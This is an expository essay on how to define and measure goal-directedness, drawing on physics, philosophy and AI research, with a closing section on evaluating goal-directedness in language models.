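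Flint counted the ball as an optimising system. He thought that optimisation comes in degrees, from the ball to the robot, and that optimising systems are a larger class than agents with goals. Altair also separates the two, as does Dovetail, a research group whose guide to terminology treats an agent as a special kind of optimisation process, one that is "trying" to make the relevant changes. If optimisation isn't the same as having a goal, the ball is not a counterexample to the definition, but the definition also doesn't explain what a goal is.

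Whether the billiard balls count as an optimiser depends on the choice of target set. Flint considered the exact positions in which the balls stop. If the target set is instead "all the balls are at rest", the system reaches it from any starting positions and speeds, even if someone moves a ball. This set is also small compared with all the ways in which the balls can move. A wound clock qualifies too, because it runs down from any position of its hands, and giving the spring a few extra turns only delays this.

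The phrase "despite disturbances" doesn't exclude these cases. A critical reviewer of Flint's essay called the phrase redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will still evolve towards the target. The reviewer thought the essay's main omission was learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas Flint's definition also covers bacteria that spread an infection and a climate that warms itself. Requiring learning would exclude the clock and the ball, but also a torpedo that homes on sound in the same way on every run.

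Flint suggested another measure that comes closer to separating goals from endings. A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley, but no change that small will make the ball roll there by itself. The tree is intermediate, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. If goals had to be retargetable, death would probably not count as one, since no tiny change to a mouse gives it some other end that it reaches as reliably. But the tree would be a doubtful case, and Flint used retargetability only to compare optimising systems, not to decide which systems are optimising.

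### What an isolated system can't do

Flint excluded the universe because its target set contains nearly all of its basin. The evenly spread gas scored only a fraction of a bit for the same reason. Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics, underlies both cases.

Suppose carts of equal mass roll along a frictionless track. Each starts somewhere between the 0 and 1 metre marks, at a speed between 1 and 2 metres per second. On a chart with position on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, the possible starting states fill a square with an area of 1. Ten seconds later, the carts could be anywhere from 10 to 21 metres along the track, but a cart at the 15-metre mark must be moving at between 1.4 and 1.5 metres per second. The possible states now fill a long, thin strip, but its area is still 1.

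Physicists describe a gas on a similar chart, called phase space, which has dimensions for the position and momentum of every molecule. Under Liouville's theorem, a group of possible states can stretch, bend and become tangled as an isolated mechanical system evolves, but its volume stays the same. *Liouville's theorem and the second law* proves this for a tiny rectangle of positions and momenta by showing that stretching in one direction exactly offsets squeezing in the other.

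One part of a system can still be confined to fewer possible states if another part spreads over more. Yudkowsky's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008) gives a miniature refrigerator as an example. Part X starts in a single known state, and part Y could be in any of four. Under the laws of this small world, Y always moves to its first state, while X moves to its second, fourth, sixth or eighth state, depending on where Y began. The whole system has four possible states both before and after. These four starting states can't all lead to the same final state of the whole, because that final state wouldn't determine where Y began.

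*Jaynes on Entropy* explains that a machine can go reliably from any state fitting description A to some state fitting description B only if B covers at least as many microstates as A. A spreading gas meets this condition because, as Bağcı and Norton note in *On Norton's No-Go Result*, equilibrium is the state with the greatest number of microstates. An isolated gas therefore spreads into a very large set of microstates rather than converging on a small target.

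But this argument is also a problem for Flint's other examples. He wanted to study physically closed systems, and he required the target set to be smaller than the basin. If an observer counts microstates, no isolated system can meet that requirement. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), made this point about the general picture of optimisation as many starting states funnelling into a few. That picture can therefore apply only to part of the world.

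The ball qualifies because Flint described it by its position and speed and left out the heat. A 10-gram marble that settles 5 centimetres lower in its bowl loses about 5 millijoules, which become heat in the marble, the bowl and the air. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of microstates by about 2 to the power of 1.7 billion billion. So if the description includes the heat, "marble at the bottom" covers far more microstates than "marble 5 centimetres higher". It scored 13 bits earlier because that calculation counted only the marble's position.

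The same is true of the sealed block of air and soil in which Flint's tree grows. He noted that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the block's atoms contain a full-grown tree, but the definition compares the target with the basin, where every arrangement contains a living tree. If the block is fully isolated, with a lamp and a battery inside, the states with a full-grown tree, a flat battery and warmer air must take up at least as much volume as the seedling states that led to them.

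Daniel C listed three ways to narrow the possible states of one part of the world without breaking the theorem. An agent can release heat into its surroundings. It can take a measurement, which leaves a record in its memory of the states it has removed. Or it can use information it already has about the part it is changing, in which case entropy need not rise anywhere. The first way applies to a heated house, but also to the marble and to a mug of cooling tea, which loses entropy to the room. The theorem therefore explains why an isolated gas has no small target, but it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a marble.

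He also tried to make the result depend less on the observer. The entropy in his account is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the state. "All 100 on the left" takes a very short program, while a typical even split needs a nearly full list of where each molecule is. A perfectly alternating arrangement also takes a short program, although an observer who only counts molecules would call it even. Someone still has to divide the world into describable states and choose a programming language, though Daniel C cites an argument that the choice of language makes little practical difference. This measure may settle how special a state is, but not whether anything was aiming at it.

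### Is death a small target?

Counting arrangements seems at first to answer Jonas, because it treats death as a failure to hit the target. Randomly shuffling a mouse's atoms would almost never produce a living mouse. Dead arrangements outnumber living ones so heavily that death scores almost no bits, whereas staying alive for another day scores an enormous number.

Flint's terms suggest the same answer. He wrote that when a disturbance pushes an optimising system out of its basin, "we say that it dies". A mouse that dies in this sense has left the basin, not reached the target.

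But an observer can also describe the mouse by its heart rate. Suppose this can be any whole number from 0 to 800 beats a minute. If fewer beats count as better, a dead mouse scores about 9.6 bits, because zero is one of 801 possible values. If the target is instead a healthy range of 500 to 700, a mouse within it scores only about 2 bits, because the range contains 201 values. Described by heart rate, death is a small target with a broad basin, since every living mouse eventually reaches it despite disturbances such as a vet's treatment.

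Yudkowsky could answer that the baseline is wrong. Heart rates are not equally likely without optimisation, because a heart that nothing maintains will stop. This answer is reasonable, and like the argument for counting microstates of the gas, it depends on knowing some physics. It doesn't help Flint, whose definition has no baseline and no rule for choosing a description.

A goal doesn't require a small set of target states. A man who smashes a vase in a temper may want nothing more than a broken vase, and there are far more ways for a vase to be in pieces than whole. He achieves almost nothing if we measure by counting arrangements, even though he does what he set out to do. Similarly, the 131 cells that die on schedule in a developing worm serve the worm by dying, although each cell's atoms have many more dead arrangements than living ones. So even if we agreed on how to count arrangements,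 requiring a small target would exclude some deaths that are goals.

### Attractors far from equilibrium

Francis Heylighen's *The meaning and origin of goal-directedness* (2022) deals with equilibrium more directly. Like Flint, Heylighen used the idea of an attractor, another name for a target set, but he held that a goal is an attractor *far from equilibrium*. The system compensates for disturbances that don't push it out of the attractor's basin. It also acts on its surroundings to stop friction and outside disturbances from bringing it to equilibrium.

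Requiring a goal to be a state that takes power to maintain excludes the marble at rest, the slack spring, the evenly spread gas and the cold corpse, however an observer describes them. A mouse that keeps its body at about 37 degrees still has a goal, and so does a house heated to 20 degrees on a freezing day. The torpedo fits less well because, although its heading towards the ship is an attractor that it needs power to maintain, the process stops when it hits the hull.

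The definition is still rather broad. The motorboat that settles at 12 knots speeds up again after a wave slows it down, and it burns fuel the whole time, so 12 knots is an attractor far from equilibrium. Heylighen might answer that the boat doesn't *act* to protect its speed. But that answer relies on a difference between acting and merely being driven, which we can't derive from the idea of an attractor.

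### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the most ambitious theory of this kind, which he first applied to the brain. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, later presented it as covering every "thing", meaning whatever an observer can statistically distinguish from everything else.

The theory identifies a thing by its *Markov blanket*, a set of boundary states that separates the inside from the outside. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. In an animal, the blanket includes the sense organs, through which the world affects the brain, and the muscles, through which the brain affects the world.

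A thing that persists spends most of its time in a limited range of states. The *surprise* of a state is −log p, where p is the probability of finding the thing in that state over the long run. A fish spends nearly all its life in water, so being on the riverbank is a very surprising state for it. *Free energy* is never less than surprise, so anything that keeps its free energy low also stays out of surprising states. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) separates the motion of such a system into a flow towards less surprising states and a circulating flow that leaves surprise unchanged. It then argues that anything in a steady state away from equilibrium "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference", which means updating its beliefs using evidence.

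Even a marble in a bowl on a vibrating table has the first of these flows. Suppose the marble's distance from the centre in any one direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Its surprise, measured in natural logarithms, is then 2 units higher at 2 centimetres than at the centre, and 4.5 units higher at 3 centimetres. Rolling downhill therefore reduces surprise, but saying so adds nothing to the statement that the marble is usually near the middle because the sides of the bowl are steep.

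A stone on a beach can apparently meet the description too. Its surface separates its inside from the air. Sunshine warms the surface and then the inside, so someone could make a fair estimate of the weather from the temperature at the stone's centre. In this weak sense the inside "infers" the outside. The 2020 paper by Friston and his colleagues explicitly applies the theory to "anything that exists". Critics object that a principle that covers stones and agents equally well can't explain what makes something an agent. It would define agency trivially, just as Jonas thought the 1943 definition did for purpose.

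Other critics have argued that the principle covers too little. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) lists several demanding assumptions behind it. The whole system, including everything outside the thing, must have a well-defined long-run distribution, and nothing may affect the inside without passing through the blanket. X-rays and gravity violate the last assumption because they act on nerve cells directly. The paper also remarks that calling the theory a mathematical principle can protect it from experimental refutation, though other researchers can still ask whether it is useful.

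In 2021 Raja and colleagues presented a version of this criticism as an argument. If the principle describes a system, the system must have a Markov blanket. Some interesting systems have none. The principle therefore doesn't describe them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the second premise, arguing that essentially all systems have blankets, in an appropriate sense, as their number of dimensions increases. These "soft" blankets don't seal the inside off completely, and even a candle flame, whose matter is always changing, may have one. The reply may rescue the principle from this objection, but it strengthens the other objection, because if almost everything has a blanket, having one doesn't indicate that a system has a goal.

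*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reviews the dispute over Markov blankets and concedes that the technical criticisms were arguably still unanswered. Critics had complained that many systems seem to have several blankets at once, that finding one in real data depends on the modeller's choices, and that the idea doesn't suit things that exchange matter with their surroundings. The last criticism is awkward for a theory best known for its account of living things. The paper traces many of these problems to an earlier focus on static blankets and proposes dynamic ones instead, which should help an observer follow a flame or a cell as its matter changes. But this proposal concerns what counts as an object, and an object need not have a goal.

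In 2018 Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues also tried to grade the things that Friston's principle covers, by distinguishing "mere" active inference from adaptive active inference. Their example of mere active inference was a pair of pendulum clocks that fall into step because they hang from the same beam. Each clock responds to the other but, unlike an organism, cannot change how it responds.

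*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) makes three finer distinctions among what it calls particles.

- An active particle has states that act on the outside. An inert one has none.
- A dissipative particle is subject to random fluctuations. A conservative one isn't.
- In an ordinary particle, the active states influence the internal states directly. In a *strange* particle they don't, so it has to infer its own actions from what it senses.

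According to the paper, strange particles look as if they seek information and pursue preferences. Stones are presumably inert, so this grading of particles answers the complaint about them better than any appeal to Markov blankets. Thermostats are harder to classify. A thermostat's switch affects its metal strip only through the boiler and the room, so the thermostat may count as strange because of its wiring, whether or not anyone would say that it infers what it has done.

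The grading also leaves open how an observer finds a system's preferences. In this theory, a system prefers the states in which it is usually found, so the preferences an observer finds depend on how long they watch. During the two years of a mouse's life, being alive is unsurprising. Over a thousand years, the same matter makes up a living mouse for only 0.2 per cent of the time, so being alive has a surprise of about 9 bits and being dead has almost none. Friston could reply that the count should stop when the mouse's boundary breaks down, because it is then no longer the same thing. For most mice this would be soon after death, but a mouse that dries out in a desert tomb can keep its skin for centuries.

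## Does inferring goals by predicting behaviour avoid the problem?

Assuming that a fox wants a rabbit lets us predict much of what the fox will do, such as that it will probably turn left if the rabbit does. Some philosophers and AI researchers say that a system has a goal if assuming it has one predicts its behaviour better than some rival description does. An observer using this test doesn't have to look for the goal in the state where the behaviour ends.

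### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, an observer uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. For example, an observer can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its alarm setting, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires.

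Inferring goals by predicting behaviour could easily be as trivial as the 1943 definition. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the example of a lectern in his lecture room that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so if a correct prediction were enough to give the lectern a desire, everything would have desires.

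He answered that the supposition adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and whoever attributed the desire to it chose one that matched this behaviour.

The same answer works for death. Someone who supposes that a mouse wants to die can predict that it will die, but we can predict that without the supposition, because all mice die. The supposition is misleading about everything the mouse does before then, because someone who believed it would expect the mouse to sit still in front of an owl. Dennett opened his essay with a story by Somerset Maugham, in which a servant meets Death in the market at Baghdad and flees on a borrowed horse to Samarra, where Death has an appointment with him that night. Knowing that the servant wanted to live helps us predict that he would borrow the horse, though we could predict without it that he would die some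 day.

Dennett also held that an observer should attribute the desires a system *ought* to have, starting with survival, food and the absence of pain, and that a harmful desire needs a special explanation. This rule makes death an unlikely goal before the observer has predicted anything, but it does so by assuming that goals are usually good for whoever has them.

A more serious difficulty is that how much it helps to assume a goal depends on what the observer already knows. A householder may find it useful to think that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, while an engineer who understands the circuit doesn't need to. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. Supposing that people want things wouldn't improve the Martians' predictions, so from their point of view people would apparently have no desires.

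Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real, objective pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can calculate the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But they would not see that many other movements, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

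This is a good reply about the stockbroker, but a similar pattern exists in a bowl, where a ball can take countless paths to the same place. Dennett accepted that the strategy works a little even for lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Dennett thought it was hopeless to try to separate systems that really have desires from those that are merely convenient to describe that way. But he thought a thermostat has far less specific beliefs than a person, since it would work just as well attached to a water tank.

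### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that says what it does in response to each input. They describe an *agent* by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually picks the best action for that goal. An observer who starts with even odds between the two uses Bayes' theorem:

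P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together assigned to the observed behaviour. M_d is the same probability for the device descriptions.

Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. Its mechanism is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a simple description.

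Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible devices chose each move by looking only at the last move and the square in front. The likelihoods from the experiments give these approximate odds:

| Path of the triangle | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
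| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient journey gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there. In another trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The triangle counted as an agent only when the calculation allowed agents to change their goals.

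Suppose an object on hilly ground can move north, south, east or west and always takes the move that leads downhill. An observer records 20 moves, five on each of four slopes that face different ways, and applies the formulas from these experiments, with the direction of the slope as the device's only input and "be lower" as the only possible goal. The formulas then give odds of about 470,000 to 1 that the object is an agent, because the agent description requires estimating only how often the object takes the best move, while the device description requires a separate estimate of the object's response to each slope.

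But an observer who knows about gravity can replace all those separate responses with one rule, "move downhill, apart from occasional errors". This rule gives the 20 moves the same probability as the goal does, so the observer is back at even odds. A ridge might help the observer decide, because an agent that planned ahead would climb it to reach a deeper valley, whereas a ball would not. On a smooth slope, the observer's conclusion depends entirely on how likely they thought each description was beforehand.

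In the general version of the theory, the observer gives longer descriptions lower initial probabilities. Orseau and colleagues noticed that if the observer also penalises devices for the time they take to compute, everything may look like an agent. They suggested correcting this by lowering the initial probabilities of agents. That may be sensible, but it means the observer must already have some idea of how common agents should be.

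### How much better than chance?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. "Maximum entropy" here refers to a statistical method, not the state in which a gas ends up. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only a few facts about a process should spread the probabilities as widely as those facts allow, to avoid assuming anything more. In MEG, the known fact is how well the system achieves some goal. The maximum entropy policy chooses actions as randomly as possible while achieving that goal equally well.

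For a system that behaves according to a policy π, and a utility function U that says how good each outcome is for the goal,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

D is a decision, Pa_D is whatever the decision depends on, and |D| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the actual decision, and the second measures how well random guessing does. The formula adds up the differences, averages them over the system's behaviour (E_π), and uses whichever level of competence predicts that behaviour best.

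For example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction therefore gives an 80 per cent probability that the mouse will go towards the cheese, and the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit.

The downhill object has four possible moves, so choosing at random would give each a probability of 1/4. If one move always takes it lower than the others, the goal of being lower predicts that move with certainty, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/4) = 2 bits per move. This is the highest score possible with four options, so the object looks fully goal-directed even though it may be just a ball.

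MEG handles Jonas's main examples better. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. A field mouse will be dead in ten years whatever it does, so it scores zero for that outcome. A system that chooses at random also scores zero, whatever the goal. The molecules in the Ehrenfest model move at random, so the gas scores zero for spreading out evenly, although it almost always does.

Easier goals also get lower scores. MacDermott and colleagues used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent had to reach the far corner without being blown off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8, in units of about 1.44 bits, when only one square counted as the goal, but between 16 and 22 when two, three or four squares did. More policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming at it. When the calculation also fitted the goal to the agent's behaviour,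 the score stayed above 32. The agent always made for the nearest goal squares, although the reward was the same for near and far ones, and a goal of reaching only the nearest squares predicted that behaviour well.

A system that does as badly as possible at a goal scores as highly as one that does as well as possible, because both are easy to predict from the goal. A mouse that perfectly avoids an owl would therefore count as fully goal-directed towards being eaten tonight. MacDermott and colleagues noted this and suggested making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. They left the adjustment out for simplicity, but an answer to Jonas that uses the score should include it.

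### Reversing the effects of an action

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Agents* that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. This is close to Wright's requirement that behaviour occur because it tends to bring about the goal. In their examples, a firm would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them, whereas a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They thought the method of Orseau and colleagues might wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

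In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. Cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. Setting off to the right gives only a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese, and setting off to the left gives 0.7. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will go left.

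The same test applies to the downhill object if its moves are separate from their effects. A ball's rolling is both the move and the effect, so imagine a toy car with a tilt sensor that sends one of four signals to its motors and always drives downhill. A technician swaps the wires so that each signal drives the car the opposite way. The car keeps sending the signal that used to take it down, and it climbs the hill. A thirsty dog walking down to a stream, however, would turn round if it found that its path now led uphill.

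By the definition of Kenton and colleagues, the dog is an agent and the car isn't. The other two methods can give the same result if the observer includes trials with the wires swapped. In those trials, the goal "be lower" predicts the wrong signal, while a device rule that links each tilt to a signal still predicts the right one, so the Bayesian comparison favours a device. With the swapped wires alone, the car's MEG score is still 2 bits a move, or −2 with the adjustment for doing badly. If half the trials have swapped wires and the observer pools them all, the car goes down as often as up and scores zero, but a dog that always noticed the change would still score 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that applying MEG to such interventions might correct its dependence on which situations the observer happens to see.

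Kenton and colleagues give two further checks. The first is to disconnect an action from all its effects, after which an agent should no longer adapt for the sake of those effects. The second is to find out which effect the agent values for its own sake. If someone puts bowls of water all over the hill, the dog no longer has a reason to care how high up it is, so it valued being lower only as a means of getting water.

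| Outcome | Does the goal predict better than chance? | Does the system adapt to bring the outcome about? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball at rest in the bowl | Yes, if rolling counts as a choice | No |
| Clock stopped | Yes, if ticking counts as a choice | No |
| Gas evenly spread | No | No |
| Organism dead | No, if avoiding death counts as negative | No, it usually adapts to stay alive |
| Thermostat's room at 20 degrees | Yes | Only with its designers included |
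| Torpedo touching the ship | Yes | Only with its designers included |

The clock shows why prediction alone isn't enough. Each tick uses up a little of the spring. If an observer assumes that the clock could have held still, the goal of having a slack spring predicts every tick and scores 1 bit each time. But if a clockmaker altered the clock so that ticking wound the spring, the clock would tick the same way.

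The thermostat fails the causal test for a similar reason. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch on the cooler when the room is cold and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues thought that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it counts as an agent. They made a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a computer program improves by trial and error. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the finished program generally doesn't unless someone retrains it.

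Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on where an observer draws its boundary. A snake that struck at poisonous frogs all its life would fail the test, but its descendants might evolve to leave them alone. The snake would then have a goal only when considered together with natural selection, which is an odd conclusion about an animal that is hunting for food.

### Choosing the variables

Even with a fixed boundary, the result can depend on how an observer sets up the model. Suppose an engineer gives the toy car a sensor that detects swapped wires and the instruction "if the wires are swapped, reverse the signal". If an observer treats the wiring as one more thing the car senses, the car's rule never changes, and the car doesn't count as an agent. If the observer instead treats the wiring as a background condition, the rule changes when the wiring does, and the car may count as an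 agent. MacDermott and colleagues made this criticism with an example of a mouse and cheese, and objected that Kenton and colleagues hadn't defined which variables should count as background conditions, or "mechanisms".

Kenton and colleagues accepted that their verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. If an observer leaves the stream out of the model of the dog, the dog may appear to value being lower for its own sake. They also assumed that experimenters can alter the relevant mechanisms and that the agent can find out about the changes. These assumptions are reasonable for a simulated mouse, but experimenters can't make food poisonous to all foxes and wait for the foxes to learn.

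The choice of variables matters for MEG too. If an observer may use a system's own actions as its goal, every system with a fixed rule gets the maximum score. A clock would then have the goal of ticking, and a lectern the goal of standing still. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. Because a system may still have a goal the observer didn't think to measure, MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

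### Does any behaviour fit any goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave a more general reason for doubt. They asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to infer both a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. But any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

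Applied to a mouse that runs from an owl, their argument gives at least four explanations:

- The mouse wants to live and chooses well.
- It wants to die and always chooses the worst way to go about it.
- It wants nothing and follows a rule that produces exactly these movements.
- It wants to make exactly these movements.

All four fit everything the mouse does. Watching it for longer can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed the observer already knew all of its behaviour, including what it would do in situations that hadn't arisen.

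They argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The suicidal mouse takes about as long to describe as the sensible one, because the description only has to reverse both the goal and the method of choosing. The mouse with no wants may be simpler still, since describing it takes little more than describing its behaviour. These arguments depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly, but it is hard to see why a natural choice of language would favour the sensible mouse.

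The causal test doesn't identify the mouse's goal either. If the mouse's burrow starts to attract owls, the mouse will stop running to it. This shows that its behaviour depends on where the owls are, but a perfectly incompetent mouse that wanted to die would make the same change. Kenton and colleagues exclude that mouse by assuming that agents choose what is best for their goals, and Dennett excludes it by starting with perfect rationality and lowering his estimate only as far as necessary.

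Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these "normative", and argue that an observer cannot learn them from observation alone. The assumptions are still very plausible. To choose the worst action every time, the suicidal mouse would have to know as much about owls as a mouse that wanted to live. People also tend to agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests they share many assumptions. An observer who relies on these assumptions has good reason to reject death as the mouse's goal, although that reason doesn't come from the mouse's behaviour alone.

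### Measurements on language models

Researchers have recently tried to measure goal-directedness in language models. MacDermott and colleagues warned that we would learn little from measuring how well a model pursues the goal of producing its own text. A useful test needs an outcome beyond producing that text, such as whether the model completes a task.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far a model uses its capabilities towards a goal someone has given it. It compares the model's performance with what its capabilities should allow, so a model that fails because it can't do arithmetic doesn't count as less goal-directed. The evaluation covered models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require several capabilities at once. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

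Suppose a model's separate abilities suggest that it could stack ten blocks, but it stacks seven. It may not have been using its abilities fully, or it may be able to do each step but be poor at combining them. It is hard to tell from the score which explanation is right. The experimenters also chose the goal, so a high score would show that the model pursues goals it is given, not that it has any of its own.

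*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals. The researchers first tested what the agent could do, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with more than one goal. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, as mirroring a maze does, and with goals that were steps towards other goals. Task difficulty affected it, as did irrelevant features that looked like goals. If an agent goes after a key that opens nothing, for example, the goal in its instructions isn't enough to predict what it does.

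The same researchers used *probes*, which are simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. They looked for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned about its task. Finding such information wouldn't show that the model uses it. It would be stronger evidence if changing the information inside the model changed its actions to match.

Experimenters can also apply the causal test to a language model without retraining it. They can tell the model that the command "left" now moves it right, and see whether it swaps its commands and still reaches the target. A model that did so would have adapted in a way that a thermostat can't. But the message, like the toy car's extra sensor, could count either as a change in the model's circumstances or as one more input to a fixed rule.
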